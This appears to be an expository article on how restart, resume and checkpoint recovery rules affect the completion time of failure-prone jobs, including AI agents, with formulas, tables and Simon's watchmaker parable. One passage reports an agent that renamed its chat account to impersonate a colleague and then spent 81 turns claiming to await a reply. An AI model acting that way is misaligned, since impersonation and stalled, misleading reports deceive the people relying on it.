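# Restarting from scratch or resuming from a checkpoint: how long a failure-prone task takes to finish

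## Jobs, failures and recovery rules

A computation, a file transfer or a long piece of office work can fail partway. The recovery rule may be to start over, continue from the point of failure, or go back to the last saved copy. Probability theorists and computer engineers have studied these rules since the early 1960s, mostly by asking how long the work takes in total, including lost attempts. The choice of rule hardly matters for short jobs, but it can determine whether a long job ever finishes in practice. The same problem now arises with AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps and can go wrong at any of them.

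### One job under four rules

Suppose a computation needs 8 hours on a machine that crashes at random. The machine runs for 5 hours and crashes, comes back, runs for another 2.5 hours, crashes again, and then stays up for the rest of the day. The example leaves out repair time because we can account for it separately. *Asymptotic Behavior of Total Times For Jobs That Must Start Over* (Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues, 2008) leaves it out for the same reason.

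Under *restart*, the same job starts over from the beginning after each crash. The first two attempts last 5 and 2.5 hours and the third takes the full eight, for a total of 15.5 hours. Under *resume*, the job continues from the exact point it had reached. It has three hours left after the first crash and half an hour left after the second, so it finishes after eight hours of running, the same as without crashes.

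*Checkpointing* falls between these. If the program saves its state every two hours, the first crash sends it back to hour 4. The second attempt runs from hour 4 to hour 6.5, when another crash sends the program back to hour 6. The last attempt takes two more hours. The total is 9.5 hours, plus the time spent saving.

Under *replace*, unlike the other rules, the operator puts the job aside after a crash and takes another from the same pile, with its own random length. Suppose the second job needs four hours and the third needs three. The machine crashes 2.5 hours into the second job and completes the third 10.5 hours after the start. A job has finished, but not the eight-hour one. The same rule describes a program whose running time changes at random each time it starts, such as a search that makes random choices.

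Some notation makes these sums general. The *job length* t is the time a job needs if nothing fails (T, when it varies at random from job to job). The *time to failure* U is how long an attempt would run before it fails, and the *total completion time* X is all the time spent until the job ends. With N failed attempts, restart gives

X = U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N + t.

For checkpointing, Sodre (2018), in *Asymptotic efficiency of restart and checkpointing*, also adds up the failed attempts but replaces the final t with the time from the last checkpoint to the end. In the example, the total is 5 + 2.5 + (8 − 6) hours. The symbol τ denotes the work between two checkpoints, which is two hours here.

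### Survival, hazard and half-life

Whether an attempt succeeds depends on how U compares with t. The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that U exceeds t, so it is also the chance that a single attempt at a job of length t gets through. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far; in symbols, −S′(t)/S(t). If the hazard has the same value λ throughout, the only survival function that fits is

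S(t) = e^(−λt).

The *half-life* is then the job length at which one attempt succeeds half the time, ln 2 / λ. If the machine in the example has a half-life of eight hours, its hazard is about 0.087 per hour, and a single attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 for an eight-hour job, 1/4 for a 16-hour job and 1/8 for a 24-hour job. A constant hazard also means that an attempt six hours old is no more likely to crash in the next hour than one that has just begun. A real machine's hazard may not be constant. Wear raises it over time, while faulty set-ups tend to cause crashes early, so the attempts that survive have a lower hazard afterwards.

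If work comes in steps and each step fails independently with probability p, the probability of surviving n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 1% failure rate per step gives a half-life of about 69 steps. *Belayer* (2026), a paper on fault tolerance in training language-model agents, relates p to clock time: under a constant hazard rate λ, a step lasting d units of time fails with probability 1 − e^(−λd). On the example machine, a ten-minute step would fail about 1.4% of the time. Here λ covers only crashes that stop the run, not everything else that can go wrong with an agent.

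### Why the number of failed attempts is geometric

After a restart, the job is the same job and the risk begins again from zero. The new attempt is therefore a statistical copy of the first, independent of what came before. Probabilists call such a moment a *renewal*. Each attempt succeeds with probability S(t), like the toss of a biased coin, and the number of failures before the first success follows the geometric distribution:

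P(N = n) = (1 − S(t))ⁿ · S(t), with mean (1 − S(t)) / S(t).

For the eight-hour job on the example machine, the mean number of failed attempts is one, and the chance of three or more is 1/8. For a 24-hour job, the mean is seven. The argument works for any survival function, not just one with a constant hazard, because it uses only the function's value at t. It does assume that every attempt starts afresh, which can be untrue in at least two ways.

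The failure rate can depend on the time of day. Asmussen, Ivanovs and Nielsen (2015), in *Time Inhomogeneity in Longest Gap and Longest Run Problems*, give the example of a local network with rush hours, where a transfer restarted at the busiest time of day faces a different risk from one started at dawn. Failures can also have a cause inside the job. Asmussen's (2015) lecture slides, *Markov Renewal Methods in Restart Problems in Complex Systems*, separate external causes, such as a power or disk failure, from problems with the task itself. A power cut is little help in predicting whether the next attempt will fail. But a bug that crashes the program at hour 5 will probably crash it at hour 5 again, in which case restarting doesn't help.

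### Failures noticed at once and failures noticed late

So far, every failure has been detected as soon as it happens. Asmussen, Fiorini and colleagues describe copying a file this way, with a transmission error aborting the copy immediately and the user beginning again. A failed attempt then takes only time U, which is less than t.

Many errors do not stop the machine. Suppose the example machine corrupts a number at hour 5 instead of crashing, and nobody finds out until someone checks the finished result. The first attempt then takes 8 hours instead of 5, the second takes 8 instead of 2.5, and the whole job takes 24 hours instead of 15.5. In general, a job of length t with N failed attempts takes X = (N + 1)t, plus the time for the checks. Detecting errors late only lengthens each failed attempt, so the number of failed attempts has the same distribution as before.

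Checkpointing is affected more, because the program saves its state at hour 6 with the corrupted number already in it, and resuming from that state restores the error. Only the copy from hour 4 is usable, and the operator has to know that. A checkpoint in the full sense is therefore a saved state that is also usable.

### Where the classification came from

*Completion times of jobs on two-state service processes and their asymptotic behavior* (Baykal-Gürsoy, Figueroa-Candia and Duan, 2024) traces the classification into resume, replace and restart to a 1962 paper by Donald Gaver on waiting lines with interrupted service. By 1965 queueing theorists had standard names for the three rules, which appear in the abstract of *Preemptive Priority Queues*: preemptive-resume, preemptive-repeat-different (replace) and preemptive-repeat-identical (restart). Computer engineers often credit the classification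 to work by Vidyadhar Kulkarni, Victor Nicola and Kishor Trivedi in 1986 and 1987.

In *On modelling the performance and reliability of multimode computer systems*, Kulkarni, Nicola and Trivedi (1986) added a single model for a computer that switches at random between fast, slow and dead modes. Each mode is labelled resume, repeat-different or repeat-identical. Useful work accumulates at the speed of the current mode, keeps its value when the machine enters a resume mode, and drops to zero when it enters either kind of repeat mode. The job ends when useful work first reaches the job's requirement. Kulkarni and colleagues also observe that repeat-different and repeat-identical coincide when all jobs have the same length. If every job needs eight hours of work, for example, replacing an interrupted job with a new one takes as long as restarting it.

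Their method also shows where restart becomes difficult. Take a fixed t, a constant hazard and instant repair, and let φ(s) be the mean of e^(−sX). This function of s, the Laplace transform, determines the whole distribution of X. Either the first attempt gets through, or it fails at some moment before t and a fresh copy of X begins, so

φ(s) = e^(−(s+λ)t) + [λ/(s+λ)] · (1 − e^(−(s+λ)t)) · φ(s),

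which rearranges to

φ(s) = (s+λ) e^(−(s+λ)t) / (s + λe^(−(s+λ)t)).

That is the renewal argument again, and it is enough when t is fixed. When the job length T is random, the result must be averaged over T. Because t appears in an exponent in the denominator, the average is not a ratio of two polynomials, which is the form that the usual Markov-chain methods require. Intuitively, restart has to keep the same length from one attempt to the next, and a chain with finitely many states cannot store a number that can take any value. Replace draws a new length for each attempt, and resume only has to track the work that remains, so those methods can handle both for a wide class of job lengths.

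Chimento and Trivedi (1993), in *The Completion Time of Programs on Processors Subject to Failure and Repair*, derived a transform for completion time with lost work and a procedure for inverting it numerically. According to Asmussen and colleagues, this gave the restart distribution for a few cases, up to about three times the mean job length, and seemed to become unstable beyond that. The very long completion times, which a user most needs to know about, lie beyond that range. Asmussen's slides label the mean of X "Easy" and its distribution "Main problem here".

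The 2008 paper got around this difficulty more than twenty years after the 1986 model. It holds the job length t fixed, applies known results on sums with a geometric number of terms, and then averages over job lengths. It shows that under restart X is heavy-tailed whenever job lengths have no upper limit. Gaver had noticed a hint of this in 1962, that the mean and the second moment of X need not exist.

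### The same terms for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a command or a web search. A surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. A *step* is one model call or one action. A *failure* is an error that ruins the attempt, so most slips don't count. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where a malformed call that the agent recovers from is an error but not a failure.

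In one log they discuss, an agent failed without crashing. It was working in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Late notice of this kind seems common. Across 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, Wang and colleagues place the origin of the error at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between that origin and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. A deviation was flagged in 31% of runs, but no response removed the damage. These results rely on annotation by a language model. In 37 of the 88 runs that also had human labels, the model put the origin earlier than the step the human annotators had marked as decisive, though the two labels mark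 somewhat different things. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. Still, for runs that do fail, losing close to the full t looks more realistic than losing only U.

Restarting an agent is not automatically a renewal either. In a new attempt at the repository task, the account would still be renamed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves matching snapshots of the agent's context (the text it works from) and its environment, and restores both together. It also gives the agent information from earlier attempts, which may well help but means that the attempts are no longer independent copies.

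Task length is harder to define for agents than for machines. The repository run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, but it made only two changes to the outside world, and those caused the harm. Benchmarks differ as well. Wang and colleagues contrast Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business with simple decisions but runs of more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), with RE-Bench, which sets time budgets of up to eight hours. They also warn that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, in which case only the original twenty belong in t and the other sixty are part of X. A step count is also a poor basis for dividing a task into stages. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) instead recommends ending each stage when the work passes a stated test, for example when the agent has found the bug.

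Three units are in common use: steps, machine time, and human time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the task. The formulas for restarting and checkpointing hold in any of them if the hazard is roughly constant in that unit, so t can stand for time in whichever unit is used. Agents' success rates are mostly measured against human time. An agent's 50% *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, equals its half-life if the hazard is constant. Experiments and bills are measured in steps, tokens and machine time. An agent may do an hour of human work in a few minutes, so a half-life in human hours gives the odds of success directly, but calculating the cost requires converting units at a rate that can differ from task to task.

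## Starting over: why expected time grows exponentially

If a job of fixed length t restarts from scratch after every failure, its total time is t for the successful run plus the time spent on failed attempts. The mean total time is therefore t plus the mean number of failed attempts multiplied by the mean length of a failed attempt.

The number of failed attempts has mean (1 − S(t)) / S(t), from the geometric distribution. For their length, let E[U; U ≤ t] stand for the average time to failure when attempts that would outlast t count as zero. Only a share 1 − S(t) of attempts fail, so a failed attempt lasts E[U; U ≤ t] / (1 − S(t)) on average. The factor 1 − S(t) cancels in the product, which leaves

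E[X] = t + E[U; U ≤ t] / S(t).

Sodre proves this formula, averaged over random job lengths, for failure times that are independent of the job and of one another. It also has a shorter form. An attempt ends at U or at t, whichever comes first, and the job needs 1/S(t) attempts on average, so

E[X] = E[min(U, t)] / S(t).

The expected completion time is the mean duration of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. No attempt lasts longer than t, the length of the job, so a job of fixed length has a finite expected completion time whenever success is possible.

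### The constant-hazard case

With a constant hazard λ, S(t) = e^(−λt), and the mean number of failed attempts is e^(λt) − 1. A failed attempt lasts 1/λ − t/(e^(λt) − 1) on average. Multiplying the two and adding t gives

E[X] = (e^(λt) − 1) / λ.

Jayasekara, Harwood and Karunasekera (2019), in *A Utilization Model for Optimization of Checkpoint Intervals*, derive the mean this way, by counting failures and working out the time lost to each. They support their model with simulations, using 250 runs per setting. The simulated failures also arrive at a constant rate, so the simulations check the algebra but don't test that assumption.

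The recursion behind the Laplace transform gives the same answer without any counting. With m for the mean total and L for the mean length of a failed attempt, it becomes

m = e^(−λt) · t + (1 − e^(−λt)) · (L + m).

Solving for m gives t + (e^(λt) − 1)L, which is the result above. Robert, Vivien and Zaidouni use this argument in *On the complexity of scheduling checkpoints for computational workflows* for a more general formula that includes repairs. If each failure also adds a fixed downtime D, the mean becomes (1/λ + D)(e^(λt) − 1), so downtime increases the time lost to each failure without changing the number of failures.

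The expected time grows exponentially only because the number of failures does. A failed attempt lasts less than 1/λ on average, however long the job is, because most attempts at a long job fail early.

For work that comes in n steps, each failing with probability p, an attempt reaches step k + 1 with probability (1 − p)^k. Adding these up for k from 0 to n − 1 gives the mean number of steps per attempt, (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p. Dividing by the chance of success gives

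E[X] = ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p,

where the step that fails counts as a step used. This is an old problem in probability. The 2015 paper by Asmussen and colleagues treats it as the wait for n successes in a row, like tossing a coin until it lands heads n times running. Three heads in a row take 14 tosses of a fair coin on average. With a 1% failure rate per step, a 69-step job takes about 100 steps on average and a 500-step job about 15,100.

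### Failures that show only at the end

When failures show only at the end, every attempt takes the full t, and with 1/S(t) attempts on average the mean is t/S(t). Under a constant hazard that is

E[X] = t · e^(λt), or n(1 − p)^(−n) in steps.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive a version of the formula for chains of language-model calls and include the work of checking in it. If each of n calls fails with probability p, and one check at the end takes as much work as c calls, the mean total work is equivalent to (n + c)(1 − p)^(−n) calls, because every attempt includes the check.

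Take a half-life of one hour, so that λ = ln 2, or about 0.693 per hour. The means are then as follows.

| Job length | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Mean total, failures noticed at once | Mean total, failures noticed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 0.27 hours | 0.30 hours |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1.44 hours | 2 hours |
| 2 hours | 25% | 4.3 hours | 8 hours |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | 21.6 hours | 64 hours |
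| 8 hours | 0.39% | 368 hours | 2,048 hours |

The eight-hour job takes about 15 days of continuous running if failures show at once, and 85 days if they show only at the end. In the third column, each extra hour of work doubles the mean and adds 1.44 hours. The mean rises just as steeply with the failure rate. Halving that rate, so that the half-life is two hours, cuts the mean for the eight-hour job from 368 hours to 43, but saves less than a minute on the 15-minute job.

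The gap between the last two columns is the time that failed attempts spend running after they have already gone wrong. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, study the effect of such delays. If an error goes unnoticed for a time d on average, and saving, recovery and downtime cost nothing, their formula reduces to

E[X] = (1/λ + d)(e^(λt) − 1).

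So every failure adds d more to the total time than it would with immediate detection. In the eight-hour job, failures occur after 1.41 hours on average but are found only at hour 8, a delay of 6.59 hours. The job fails 255 times on average, so these delays add up to 1,680 hours, which is the whole difference between 368 and 2,048 hours.

For long jobs, late detection multiplies the mean completion time by about λt, or roughly 5.5 in this example. That is a large increase, but the exponential factor is the same in both columns, so even detecting every failure immediately doesn't make a job that is many half-lives long practical.

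### Why restarting short jobs is harmless

Expanding the exponential for small λt gives

(e^(λt) − 1)/λ = t + λt²/2 + λ²t³/6 + …

For a job much shorter than 1/λ, only the first two terms matter, and the expected loss is about λt²/2. The chance of a failure is about λt, and a failure happens halfway through on average, wasting t/2. If failures are detected only at the end, each one wastes the full t, and the expected loss is about λt².

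For the 15-minute job, λt²/2 is 1.3 minutes, and the exact loss is 1.4 minutes. A five-minute job on the same machine loses about nine seconds. Saving intermediate states would hardly be worth the effort for jobs this short. At t = 1/λ, which is 1.44 hours here, restarting adds 72% to the job's length, and for longer jobs the loss soon exceeds the time the job would take without failures.

### If the hazard changes during an attempt

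The exponential result assumes a constant hazard, independent attempts, nothing carried over from a failed attempt, and unlimited retries. The curve is exponential because the hazard is constant.

In the general formula, E[min(U, t)]/S(t), the numerator levels off at the mean time to failure as t grows, provided that mean is finite. For long jobs, then,

E[X] ≈ E[U] / S(t).

The mean grows like 1/S(t) for any S. Asmussen and colleagues state the corresponding result for the number of restarts in their 2008 paper, which assumes a finite mean time to failure throughout. If the hazard is constant, S(t) decays exponentially, so the mean grows exponentially.

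Now suppose the time to failure has a power-law tail, for instance

S(t) = (1 + t/a)^(−2).

The hazard is 2/(a + t), which falls as an attempt gets older. The integral is easy here, and the mean works out at

E[X] = t + t²/a.

That expected time is quadratic in the job's length. For a half-life of one hour, a is about 2.41 hours. A one-hour job then takes 1.41 hours on average, against 1.44 with a constant hazard. But the eight-hour job takes 34.5 hours instead of 368, and a 16-hour job takes 122 hours instead of about 94,500, which is nearly 11 years. Up to one hour, the two survival curves never differ by much more than two percentage points, so measurements on short jobs would be a very poor guide to whether expected time grows quadratically or exponentially for longer ones.

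Restarting adds even less time when the tail is heavier. If the exponent α is below 1 instead of 2, the mean time to failure is infinite and the 1/S(t) rule no longer applies. The mean total time then approaches t/(1 − α), so with α = 1/2 restarting only doubles the time a long job takes.

Expected time can also grow faster than exponentially. If the hazard rises in proportion to the age of the attempt, and half of attempts still fail within the first hour, the probability of surviving t hours is S(t) = 2^(−t²). An eight-hour job would then need 2⁶⁴ attempts on average.

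Robert and colleagues acknowledge that Weibull and log-normal failure times, whose hazards vary with age, are considered more realistic than the exponential ones in their proof. They add that no closed formula is known for the mean under these distributions. Part of the difficulty is that a large machine has many processors. When one fails and the job restarts, the others keep their age, so the next attempt doesn't face the same risk as the last. Dropping the constant hazard therefore also undermines the assumption that attempts are independent.

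### If attempts depend on one another

The 2015 paper by Asmussen and colleagues, the source of the rush-hour example, also gives an exact threshold for a machine that deteriorates over time. For a job of length t, the threshold failure rate at clock time s is (log s)/t. If the machine's failure rate stays below a fixed fraction of this threshold, the job is certain to finish eventually. If the rate stays above a fixed multiple of the threshold, with the multiple greater than 1, there is a positive chance that the job never finishes. The threshold is lower for longer jobs, so a machine that is certain to finish a short job may never finish a long one.

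Asmussen and colleagues show that, for some failure rates close to the threshold, a job finishes with probability 1 but has an infinite mean completion time. These rates keep rising forever, which no operator would allow, but the result still shows the risk of applying a mean measured in the first week to a system that is getting worse.

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound that does not assume errors are independent, for the case where errors show only when a check runs at the end. Suppose the chance of an error at the next step always stays between a lower limit and an upper limit below 1, whatever happened in earlier steps and attempts. The expected time then lies between the values that the formula gives at those two limits. It therefore still grows exponentially when attempts depend on each other, as long as the lower limit is above zero. No such lower limit would exist for an agent that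 learned enough from each failure to push its error rate towards zero.

The bound can be very loose, however. For a 100-step job with error rates between 3% and 7%, it allows anything from about 2,100 to about 142,000 steps, not counting the checks. It shows that expected time grows exponentially with the number of steps in the job, but it is little help in predicting how long a particular job will take.

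Zhao and colleagues also tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. The task was a chain of 16 calculations, each multiplying a number by one constant, adding another constant, and keeping the last 16 digits. A program checked the final result and sent the model back to the start if the result was wrong. The researchers had already measured an error rate of about 4.9% per step. They used it to predict an average of 2.230 attempts per chain, and the model needed an average of 2.083.

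That is a good prediction, but it is weak evidence for exponential growth because the half-life at this error rate is about 14 steps, and the chain is barely longer than that. The power-law curve above, scaled to the same half-life, gives 2.19 attempts, slightly closer to the measurement. Zhao and colleagues also found that error rates varied sharply from one state in the chain to another, and concluded that a single pooled rate with independent errors doesn't describe their data. A chain that contains a hard state will tend to fail there again after a restart.

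### If something carries over, or the retries run out

The exponent contains the full t because every attempt starts with all the work still to do. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, a 2026 paper on agents that repair software, relaxes this assumption. It proposes a controller that watches a run step by step, stops it when failure looks likely, and starts a new attempt that keeps the edits already made to the code, because a failed run may still contain useful work.

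In that design, stopping early shortens failed attempts, which at best cuts the eight-hour job's mean time from 2,048 hours to 368. If false alarms stopped one good attempt in ten just before the end, the mean would rise to about 409 hours. Keeping useful edits shortens the job itself. If the first failed attempt left only four hours of work, finishing it would take 21.6 hours on average, even if no further edits were kept. This assumes the edits are sound. If they contain the error that made the first attempt fail, keeping them can be worse for the agent than starting over.

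In practice, operators also limit the number of retries. With a limit of ten attempts and immediate detection of failures, the eight-hour job runs for only about 14 hours on average before it finishes or the operator gives up, but it has less than a 4% chance of finishing. Limiting retries keeps the expected time short, but the chance of success then falls roughly exponentially as the job gets longer.

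### A large mean without a heavy tail

An exponentially growing mean might suggest that completion times are wildly unpredictable, with rare jobs that run for thousands of times the average. For a job of fixed length that is wrong. The 2008 paper by Asmussen and colleagues shows that the chance of exceeding x falls exponentially in x:

P(X > x) ≈ C · e^(−γx) for large x,

where C and γ depend on the job length and the failure distribution. Under a constant hazard, γ is the solution other than λ itself of

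γe^(−γt) = λe^(−λt).

For the eight-hour job with a one-hour half-life, γ is about 0.00277 per hour and C is close to 1. Half of such jobs finish within about 257 hours, and the share still running then halves every 250 hours. Only about one job in 26,000 takes more than ten times the mean. The chance of taking more than twenty times the mean is smaller by another factor of about 26,000. With a power-law tail of exponent 2, it would be smaller by a factor of four.

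The mean's growth shows how expected completion time changes with job length t, while the tail shows how much completion time varies between runs of the same job. With the power-law failure times above, the mean grows only quadratically, but a job of fixed length still has an exponentially falling tail, because the 2008 result holds for any failure distribution that gives the job some chance of success. As t increases, γ shrinks towards zero and the tail falls more slowly, so job lengths that vary without an upper limit produce a heavy tail.

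## Resuming from checkpoints: why expected time grows linearly

A job that resumes from the exact point of failure never repeats any work, so its total time is the job length plus the time for repairs. To include repair time, as Asmussen and colleagues note in their 2008 paper, one has to count the failures. Under a constant hazard λ the count is easy. The job runs for exactly t hours, so it fails λt times on average. If each repair takes a time D, and nothing fails during repairs, the mean is

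E[X] = t + λtD = (1 + λD)t.

With checkpoints, the eight-hour job with a half-life of one hour fails about 5.5 times on average and takes about 8.6 hours, including six-minute repairs. If it has to start over after each failure, it fails 255 times on average, because every failure adds running time in which the machine can fail again.

Resuming a job exactly where it failed requires a record of its state that is always current. Checkpoints take fewer resources to maintain, but the job must repeat some work after each failure.

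### A series of short restarts

If a job saves its state after every τ hours of work, a failure can only destroy work from the current segment. The job is then a series of t/τ short jobs, each of length τ, and each starts over when it fails. By the restart formula, a segment takes (e^(λτ) − 1)/λ on average. Means add up, so

E[X] = (t/τ) · (e^(λτ) − 1)/λ.

The job length t appears only as a multiplier, so doubling it doubles the expected time. Kulkarni, Nicola and Trivedi (1990), in *Effects of checkpointing and queueing on program performance*, studied a model where, unlike in earlier models, the program can also save its state while it is redoing lost work. They found the same contrast for long jobs: the expected time grows linearly with job length if the program uses checkpoints and exponentially if it doesn't.

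The exponential remains, but it now contains τ instead of t. The means below are for the eight-hour job with a one-hour half-life, assuming that saves take no time.

| Work between checkpoints | Mean number of failures | Mean total | Hours spent per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 | 8.7 hours | 1.09 |
| 30 minutes | 6.6 | 9.6 hours | 1.20 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 11.5 hours | 1.44 |
| 2 hours | 12 | 17.3 hours | 2.16 |
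| 4 hours | 30 | 43.3 hours | 5.41 |
| No checkpoints | 255 | 368 hours | 46 |

The last column is the slope of the straight line. The slope rises gently while τ is below the half-life and steeply above it, as the restart mean does.

If a task has n steps, each failing with probability p, and saves after every k steps, it takes an average of (n/k) · ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1)/p steps to finish. A 500-step task with a 1% failure rate per step takes about 15,100 steps on average if it restarts from scratch after each failure, and 529 if it saves after every ten steps.

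Linear growth doesn't require a constant hazard, as long as every failure leads to a fresh attempt. A segment may begin when the current attempt is already old and unusually likely to fail, but that attempt can fail only once. After that, the segment is an ordinary restart job of length τ. So no segment takes more than

τ + E[min(U, τ)]/S(τ)

on average, wherever in the job it comes. With a hazard that rises in proportion to the age of the attempt, as in an earlier example, the eight-hour job needed 2⁶⁴ attempts. With hourly checkpoints, half of fresh attempts survive a segment and none lasts more than an hour, so a segment takes at most 1 + 1/0.5 = 3 hours on average and the whole job at most 24. A machine that deteriorates with clock time is a different matter, because its later attempts aren't fresh, and segments of the same length then take longer and longer.

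### Fixed spacing or a fixed number

The straight line also depends on giving longer jobs more checkpoints. Suppose instead that every job has K equal segments, however long it is. Then τ = t/K, and the mean becomes

E[X] = K(e^(λt/K) − 1)/λ.

This is exactly the restart mean for a machine with hazard λ/K. Cutting a job into eight segments is therefore as good as making the machine eight times more reliable, but the growth is still exponential. With a one-hour half-life:

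| Job length | Starting over | Eight equal segments | A checkpoint every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 368 hours | 11.5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| 16 hours | 94,500 hours | 34.6 hours | 23.1 hours |
| 40 hours | 1.6 trillion hours | 358 hours | 57.7 hours |
| 80 hours | 1.7 × 10²⁴ hours | 11,800 hours | 115 hours |

It is easy to use the same number of checkpoints for short and long tasks by accident. An office that saves a copy of a document after the outline, the draft and the revision has three checkpoints whether the document is five pages long or 500.

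The mean completion time depends on the spacing of checkpoints as well as their number. If the eight-hour job has one four-hour segment and divides the other four hours equally among seven, the mean rises from 11.5 hours to about 26.5, of which the long segment accounts for 21.6. Bougeret, Casanova and colleagues prove in *Checkpointing strategies for parallel jobs* that equal segments give the lowest mean under a constant hazard. Equal spacing was already common, but they believe theirs is the first rigorous proof. The mean time for a segment rises more and more steeply with its length, so lengthening one segment adds more time than shortening another by the same amount saves. In their solution, the best number of segments is proportional to the amount of work, apart from rounding, so the best policy keeps the spacing fixed and its expected time grows linearly with the work.

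Asmussen, Lipsky and Thompson (2014), in *Checkpointing in Failure Recovery in Computing and Data Transmission*, reach a similar conclusion about long delays. For a job of fixed length under a constant hazard, keeping the largest gap between checkpoints small matters most.

Equal spacing between checkpoints is no longer justified when the failure rate changes with an attempt's age. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues note in *A survey on checkpointing strategies* that logs from real machines often fit distributions in which failures are most frequent early on. The gaps between checkpoints should then lengthen as an attempt goes on. They still consider equal spacing good enough in many cases, though nobody knows how far it is from the optimum.

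### The cost of saving and recovering

Saves take time, and so do recoveries. Let C be the time to save the state, R the time to load it again after a failure, and D the downtime before loading can begin. Robert and colleagues derive the exact mean for one segment under a constant hazard:

e^(λR) · (1/λ + D) · (e^(λ(τ+C)) − 1).

Each cost enters in its own way. The saving time C joins τ in the exponent because a failure during the save destroys the whole segment. A recovery can itself fail, so it is another short restart job, of length R. It needs e^(λR) attempts on average, each after a downtime D, which makes its mean length

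D·e^(λR) + (e^(λR) − 1)/λ.

A segment fails e^(λ(τ+C)) − 1 times on average. The formula adds the work lost and one complete recovery for each failure to the final successful run. Robert and colleagues mention an earlier published version that is slightly wrong because it includes a recovery before the first attempt, when there is nothing to recover from.

Multiplying by t/τ gives the mean for the whole job, which is still linear in t. But τ now affects the number of saves as well as the exponent, so shorter segments no longer always help. If saves and recoveries each take three minutes in the eight-hour job, with no downtime and a save after every segment, including the last, the mean is 12.8 hours with hourly checkpoints and 11.0 hours with one every 15 minutes. The mean rises to 13.9 hours with a checkpoint every five minutes, and to 33.9 hours with one every minute, because three minutes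 of saving then follow each minute of work. The best interval is roughly √(2C/λ), the Young/Daly formula that Bautista-Gomez and colleagues survey. Here it is 23 minutes, which gives a mean of 10.9 hours.

With these overheads, a job shorter than about half an hour finishes sooner on average without intermediate checkpoints.

Jayasekara and colleagues study the same trade-off for systems that process an endless stream of data. Such work has no completion time, so they calculate the share of time spent on useful work. In their example, failures come every 200 minutes on average, a save takes five minutes, and detecting and recovering from a failure takes ten. The best cycle lasts about 46 minutes, including the save, and gives a useful share of 75%. By their formula, the share would be 46% with a ten-minute cycle and 54% with a 200-minute cycle. The recovery time lowers all these figures by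 the same factor, so it doesn't affect which cycle is best.

They also ran experiments with Apache Flink, a widely used stream-processing program, and report that the calculated interval improved the useful share in every case. They estimate that the default intervals in such programs would suit a system that fails about once in 19 days. Such an interval can be far too long for a large system, which fails much more often.

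### Simon's watchmakers

The best-known illustration of these sums is Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers, which *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses to explain why complex systems tend to consist of stable parts. Tempus and Hora both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and both have to put down their work whenever a customer telephones. Tempus's unfinished watch then falls to pieces, and he has to start over. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, so he loses only his work on the unfinished assembly when a customer calls. Simon supposes a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, and estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

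Tempus has a restart job of 1,000 steps. If an interrupted step counts as a step used, he needs on average

(0.99^(−1000) − 1)/0.01 ≈ 2,316,257 steps.

Hora must complete 100 small subassemblies, ten larger ones and the watch itself, for a total of 111 assemblies of ten steps each. Each assembly takes (0.99^(−10) − 1)/0.01, or about 10.573, steps on average, so a watch takes him about 1,174. Tempus takes about 1,974 times as long, roughly half of Simon's figure.

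Saltzer (1996) derives the same means from a recurrence in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer engineering course at MIT. On average, a watchmaker needs T = 1/(1 − p) tries to add the next part, and before each try he must assemble all the earlier parts. If S_k is the mean number of steps to assemble k parts, then S_k = T + T·S_(k−1), with S₀ = 0. The solution is the formula above.

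Simon derives the figure of 4,000 from three ratios. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies to Tempus's one. Tempus loses about 100 parts' work per interruption and Hora about five, a ratio of 20. Tempus also needs about 20,000 times as many attempts as Hora for each assembly he completes. Simon multiplies 20 by 20,000 and divides by 111, which gives about 3,600, and rounds up to 4,000.

Saltzer traces the mistake to the ratio of 20, which compares the work lost per interruption, but the calculation needs a figure per assembly. In the restart formula, the mean total is the number of attempts multiplied by the average length of an attempt, successful or not. Nearly all of Tempus's attempts end in an interruption, after about 100 steps. But nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten steps, so his average attempt lasts 9.56 steps, not five. The correct ratio is therefore 10.5, which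 accounts for nearly all of the error, and rounding accounts for the rest.

In the parable, saving progress also takes extra work. Even if the telephone never rang, Hora would need 1,110 steps for a watch that Tempus could assemble in 1,000, because Hora also has to put the finished subassemblies together. Those 110 extra steps are more than the interruptions add, which is only about 64. Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. If the chance of an interruption at each step is one in 1,000, Tempus needs 1,720 steps and Hora 1,116. At one in 10,000, Tempus is faster, with 1,052 steps against 1,111.

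With 10,000 parts and a 1% chance of interruption, Hora needs 1,111 subassemblies and about 11,700 steps, ten times as many as before. Tempus needs more than 10⁴⁵ steps. Hora's time grows in proportion to the number of parts, n, because he has to build the subassemblies one at a time. Simon writes that the time to assemble n elements in groups of s is proportional to log_s n, the number of levels. That can hold for his real subject, biological evolution, where the subassemblies at one level can form at the same time. Simon also warns against taking the numerical estimate seriously for evolution, because its assumptions are unrealistic.

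### Corrupted and missing checkpoints

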